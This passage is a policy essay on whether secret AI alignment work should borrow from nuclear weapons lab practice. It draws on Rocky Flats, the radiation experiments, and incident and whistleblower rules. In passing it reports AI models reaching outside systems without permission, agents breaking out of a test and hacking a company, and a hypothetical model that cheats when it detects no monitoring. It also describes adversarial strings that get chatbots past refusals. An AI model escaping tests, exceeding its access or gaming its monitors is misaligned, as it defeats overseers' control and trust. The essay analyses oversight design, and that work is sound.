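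Experts can also criticize each other in secret. Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's warhead work, and the government sometimes brings in academics with clearances. In 2006 one such group, JASON, reviewed the laboratories' research on how plutonium ages. It concluded that most types of plutonium core would last at least a century, much longer than earlier official estimates. This is good evidence that outsiders can improve secret work. But the government grants the clearances and chooses the questions, so this kind of review is least dependable when the government doesn't want to know the answer.

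Secrecy could also keep findings from the developers who need them. The White House's framework for testing AI models shows how this can happen. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that officials had classified the tests and thresholds but not the framework itself, which was unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Officials had largely left developers of open-source models out of this preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The White House had still not released the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

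The framework concerns hacking ability, not alignment research, but the case shows that officials may withhold more than the classification rules require and that big companies are likely to be told first. Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, also points out that the government has no public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to new models.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the six companies that signed the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. At these meetings, the companies could share alignment methods with each other without publishing them. This would not help universities, smaller developers or companies in China.

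### Why a safety method differs from a bomb design

A country that shares its bomb design arms its rivals, so the design becomes worth less to that country. By contrast, if an uncontrolled AI system could harm people everywhere, the inventor of a method for making AI safe usually benefits when rivals use it too.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose five companies each have a 2 percent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and a new method cuts that to 1 percent for any company that uses it. These numbers are invented. If the accidents are independent and each company has a chance r, the chance of at least one accident is

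1 − (1 − r)⁵.

When only the inventor uses the method, one of the five factors changes from 0.98 to 0.99.

| Who uses the method | Chance of at least one accident in a year |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.6% |
| Only the inventor | 8.7% |
| All five companies | 4.9% |

Keeping the method secret gives up most of its benefit. Even if publishing it also helped companies build more dangerous models, publishing would still be safer as long as each company's risk stayed below about 1.8 percent. The risk would reach that level only if the side effects cancelled four-fifths of the improvement.

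The calculation assumes that rivals would use the method, but some might not, especially if it made their models slower or more expensive. The calculation also gives all five companies equal weight. Supporters of a single national project could answer that if one developer were far ahead, nearly all of the danger would come from that developer, and sharing would matter much less. The value of openness therefore depends partly on whether several serious competitors are racing, as they are now.

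The weapons laboratories have their own example of a safety method worth sharing. In the early 1960s Sandia helped develop permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a warhead without a code. American officials described the idea in public, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy it, since an unauthorized launch from either side could have started a war. But after September 11, 2001, the US government considered giving the technology to Pakistan and decided against it, partly for legal reasons, though it helped Pakistan guard its weapons in other ways. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, told the New York Times in 2007 that any country with nuclear weapons should get help with the locks.

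The United States could share the idea of a lock at little risk, but Pakistan might have learned something about American warheads from the working parts. Some alignment research has the same problem.

### Results that are risky to share

One of the best-known alignment methods also made AI far more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times larger without this training. The method became a basis for commercial chatbots, so it probably sped up the AI race that worries many alignment researchers. It also made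 models better at following instructions, and it is hard to see how anyone could have published a way to do that without also helping companies build more useful products.

Other research shows how to defeat safeguards. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of seemingly meaningless characters that got chatbots to answer harmful requests. They developed the strings on freely available models, and many also worked on commercial ones. The group warned the companies before publishing. A short delay like this gives developers time to respond, but permanent secrecy would have left most of them unaware of the weakness.

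Tests for deception can also lose their value once published. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include papers describing the tests. A model that has learned to recognize the tests may behave well only when it detects one. Researchers can usually publish the general method and keep the exact questions private.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues count balancing security with productivity among the problems that have no neat technical solution. That seems right for alignment research, because a single paper can contain a safety method, a way to improve performance and a recipe for an attack. Somebody has to separate them, because a rule that treats whole papers as either secret or harmless will often be wrong.

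### Contamination at Rocky Flats

From 1952 to 1989 the Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium cores for nuclear weapons. After a large fire there in 1969, Edward Martell, a chemist at an atmospheric research center in nearby Boulder, tested soil outside the plant and found plutonium. The Atomic Energy Commission confirmed the contamination but traced most of it to leaking drums of waste oil rather than the fire. The drums had leaked onto open ground for years, and the wind had carried contaminated dust off the site. Managers had known about the leaks, but the people living nearby had not.

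The plant's legal position made outside checks harder. DOE claimed that the Atomic Energy Act exempted its weapons plants from ordinary hazardous-waste law, until a federal court rejected this in a 1984 case about Y-12. By 1986 DOE officials had admitted in an internal memo that some waste operations at Rocky Flats were illegal.

On June 6, 1989, more than 70 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the government-owned plant. They got in by arranging a meeting on the pretext of discussing a terrorist threat. The FBI had already flown over the plant at night with infrared cameras because it suspected that workers were secretly burning waste in an incinerator that plant officials had said was closed. Investigators never proved this, but in 1992 Rockwell International, the contractor, pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and agreed to pay $18.5 million.

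Rocky Flats is strong evidence that a secret site can remain dangerous for years while its overseers know about the problem. It is weaker evidence that classification was to blame, because leaking drums were not a weapons secret and ordinary chemical companies also dumped waste in those decades. Secrecy contributed less directly, by keeping inspectors and neighbors at a distance and by making it seem natural for DOE to regulate itself.

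### The radiation experiments

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. Hardly any of the patients knew what they were getting. The doctors wanted to know how long plutonium stays in the body so they could set safe exposure limits for workers.

In an April 1947 memo, O. G. Haywood, an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, told staff to classify documents about human experiments if the documents "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The memo is unusually good evidence because Haywood wrote down a reason other than national security, which is the reason officials usually give when accused of hiding something.

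Representative Edward Markey's 1986 report on the experiments attracted little attention. In November 1993 the reporter Eileen Welsome identified several of the plutonium patients in the Albuquerque Tribune. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary then began opening the records, as part of the same push for openness that officials later told Rudman's panel had weakened security. In 1995 a presidential committee reported that the government had sponsored about 4,000 radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. The plutonium injections were not typical, since most of the experiments used small doses that were unlikely to hurt anybody, and doctors had published many of them.

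When Welsome's articles appeared in 1993, executive orders had banned officials since 1978 from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. A secret alignment institute would need more than a rule against abusing secrecy, because outsiders can't enforce such a rule on documents they don't know about.

### What outside bodies changed

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency whose staff can see classified material at DOE's weapons sites. The board publishes its safety recommendations, except for any classified parts, and the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each one. The board can't fine anyone or close a building. In 1992 Congress gave states clear power to fine federal sites for breaking hazardous-waste laws. In 1997 President Clinton ordered new protections for the subjects of classified research,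 including informed consent and a review board with at least one member from outside the government.

These reforms opened secret sites to checks without publishing weapons designs. It is hard to say how many accidents they prevented, because nobody can compare the weapons complex with the same complex without a safety board. DOE seems to have found the board a nuisance. In 2018 it issued an order limiting the board's access to sites and staff, and Congress responded the next year by strengthening the board's legal right to information.

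### How reports of AI misbehavior would fare

If a model under test at a secure institute opened files it had no permission to read, an alignment researcher would consider it an important finding, but the security office would treat it as unauthorized access to secrets, and the person who set up the test would be an obvious suspect. Under a zero-tolerance policy, the researcher might keep quiet, as some Los Alamos employees said they would. The researcher could also stop running tests likely to produce such behavior, which no inventory or audit would reveal because there would be no hidden incident to find.

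Such incidents already happen at companies. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached outside systems without permission during evaluations, according to Mascellino, and Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents. At a classified site, the decision to tell the public might belong to officials who would prefer to keep an incident secret.

The main American rules on reporting AI incidents come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state in confidence. Most of the law's categories of incident involve death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state said this did not meet the threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Alignment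 researchers would want to hear about events like this, in which a model did something alarming but nobody got hurt.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) supports California's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims, but wants the state to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

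The resulting recommendations would widen incident reporting, require independent checks throughout a model's development, and let the state order a shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). California also recently enacted laws to set up a framework for independent verifiers and a registry of AI auditors.

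Moving the work to a federal site could exempt it from these state rules. States generally can't regulate federal operations without Congress's consent, which is why the 1992 law on fines mattered. Unless Congress said otherwise, a company's alignment team might have fewer binding duties to report incidents after the move.

Federal oversight is still mostly voluntary or unfinished. A bipartisan Senate bill proposed in October would have the defense secretary set reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The independence of federal testers is also in question. Officials at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI center, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, 2026, *AP sources*). Testers who answer to political staff may find it harder to publish unwelcome results, though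 the request does not prove that anyone changed a result.

People inside AI companies have weak protection if they speak up. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to promise that he would never criticize the company. It explains that federal law protects private employees mainly when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that much dangerous AI work is legal. California's SB 53 protects warnings about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of workers the law covers.

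A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect AI employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody has broken the law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill with similar protections that would also cover contractors.

A government site might give employees who speak out more legal protection, because another federal law already covers employees of most government contractors when they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But employees can disclose secrets only to people authorized to receive them, such as an inspector general or certain members of Congress. Someone who loses a job for speaking out may therefore be unable to describe the problem to the next employer, as a worker at an ordinary company could. Employees also need a clearance to keep the job, and since a 1988 Supreme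 Court decision, judges have generally refused to second-guess decisions about clearances.

| Rule | Status | Would it work at a secret federal site? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 incident reports | In force | Doubtful without Congress's consent |
| California's wider reporting and independent checks | Proposed in November 2026 | Doubtful for the same reason |
| AI whistleblower protections in the defense bill | Proposed in June 2026 | Probably, since they cover contractors |
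| Existing protection for contractors' employees | In force | Partly, since few people may hear secret complaints |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Perhaps, if a company that signed it ran the site |

### An imaginary institute

Suppose the government builds an alignment institute, a university runs it, and AI companies supply the models. The institute has 300 researchers, 50 of whom work directly with model weights. It is separate from the weapons laboratories and does no work on making models more capable. One director is responsible for both science and security, as the Hamre commission recommended.

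The institute sorts its material into four groups.

| Material | Who has access | What it publishes | Who reviews the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 50 named researchers, on isolated computers | Nothing | Security staff and outside inspectors |
| Dangerous-capability results | The test team, the model's developer and cleared officials | A summary, without working details | A panel of scientists and security staff, every year |
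| Alignment methods | All staff and visitors, with or without clearances | Everything within 30 days, unless the panel objects in writing | An appeals board outside the institute |
| Incident reports | The safety office within a day, other developers within three days | A summary within 90 days | An independent safety board |

The rules for model weights come from the losses at Los Alamos. Wen Ho Lee could move secret files to an open network by himself, so the institute requires two people to approve any transfer out of its isolated system. Researchers can run experiments inside that system without approval. Investigators reconstructed Lee's copying in detail, so there is strong evidence that a trusted employee can exploit an unmonitored route. But researchers would want to take out results every day, and some records of a model's internal activity are very large, so approval could become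 a formality. To prevent this, the institute would have to keep most analysis inside the system and limit the size of transfers.

Dangerous-capability results include working attacks and instructions for making weapons. Each restriction lapses unless the panel gives a reason for it and renews it every year. This rule is a response to the PARD label at Los Alamos, which is strong evidence that a convenient label can leave valuable files poorly protected. Hamre's warning about vague labels is weaker evidence, because it rests mainly on interviews. Automatic expiry could be a serious mistake for something like a recipe for a virus, which will be no safer in a year. For biological and chemical weapons, it would be better to require the panel's agreement before releasing anything.

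The institute publishes alignment methods by default because they are most valuable when everyone uses them. The studies of gene data and wartime patents are fairly strong evidence for openness in general, but nobody has repeated them for alignment. A 30-day review is too short to predict how a method will change the industry, and critics could cite reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. However, a longer review might not predict it either.

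The panel could also become too cautious, because a member could lose a career for approving a dangerous paper but would suffer no consequences for blocking a harmless one. Publishing the number of blocked papers each year would at least make excessive caution visible. Including scientists should help too. Hamre argued in Issues in Science and Technology that scientists will protect secrets if the procedures are clear and they help make policy.

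The institute borrows its rules for reporting incidents from aviation. Anyone who reports an honest mistake within a day keeps their job and clearance, and anyone who hides one is severely punished. Reports can't reduce the university's fee. Baker and Hamilton's interviews support these rules, but they are anecdotes from frightened laboratory staff, and no one has shown that lenient reporting rules reduce losses of secrets. As at the weapons laboratories, investigators would still have to check each report, and Congress would have to write any protection from prosecution into law.

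For example, a researcher working under these rules might discover that a company's unreleased model behaves well when it detects monitoring software and cheats when it does not.

1. The researcher reports the finding to the safety office that day. The test had accidentally given the model access to another team's files, but the prompt report protects the researcher from punishment.
2. Within three days the institute tells the company what happened. It also warns other developers that this kind of monitoring can fail, without naming the company.
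3. The panel divides the researcher's paper. The institute publishes the method for detecting the cheating within 30 days and holds back the exact test questions, so future models can't learn them.
4. The safety board sees the full record. Within 90 days it publishes a summary and says whether the company has fixed the problem.

The company might dislike this enough to stop supplying models. If access were voluntary, the company would have a kind of veto over the institute, and researchers might soften their reports to keep their access. A law requiring companies to supply their models would remove that veto, but needing such a law would make the institute much harder to create.

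The safety board is modeled on the one that oversees DOE's nuclear sites. Its members hold clearances, choose their own questions and can go to Congress without the director's permission. Rocky Flats is strong evidence that a secret site needs an independent overseer like this, since internal overseers there knew about illegal operations and let them continue. The evidence that such a board would succeed is only moderate. A small board may rely on the institute to explain what the institute's tests mean. Given the 2018 order on access, it would also be sensible for the law to guarantee from the start that the board can see records and talk to staff.
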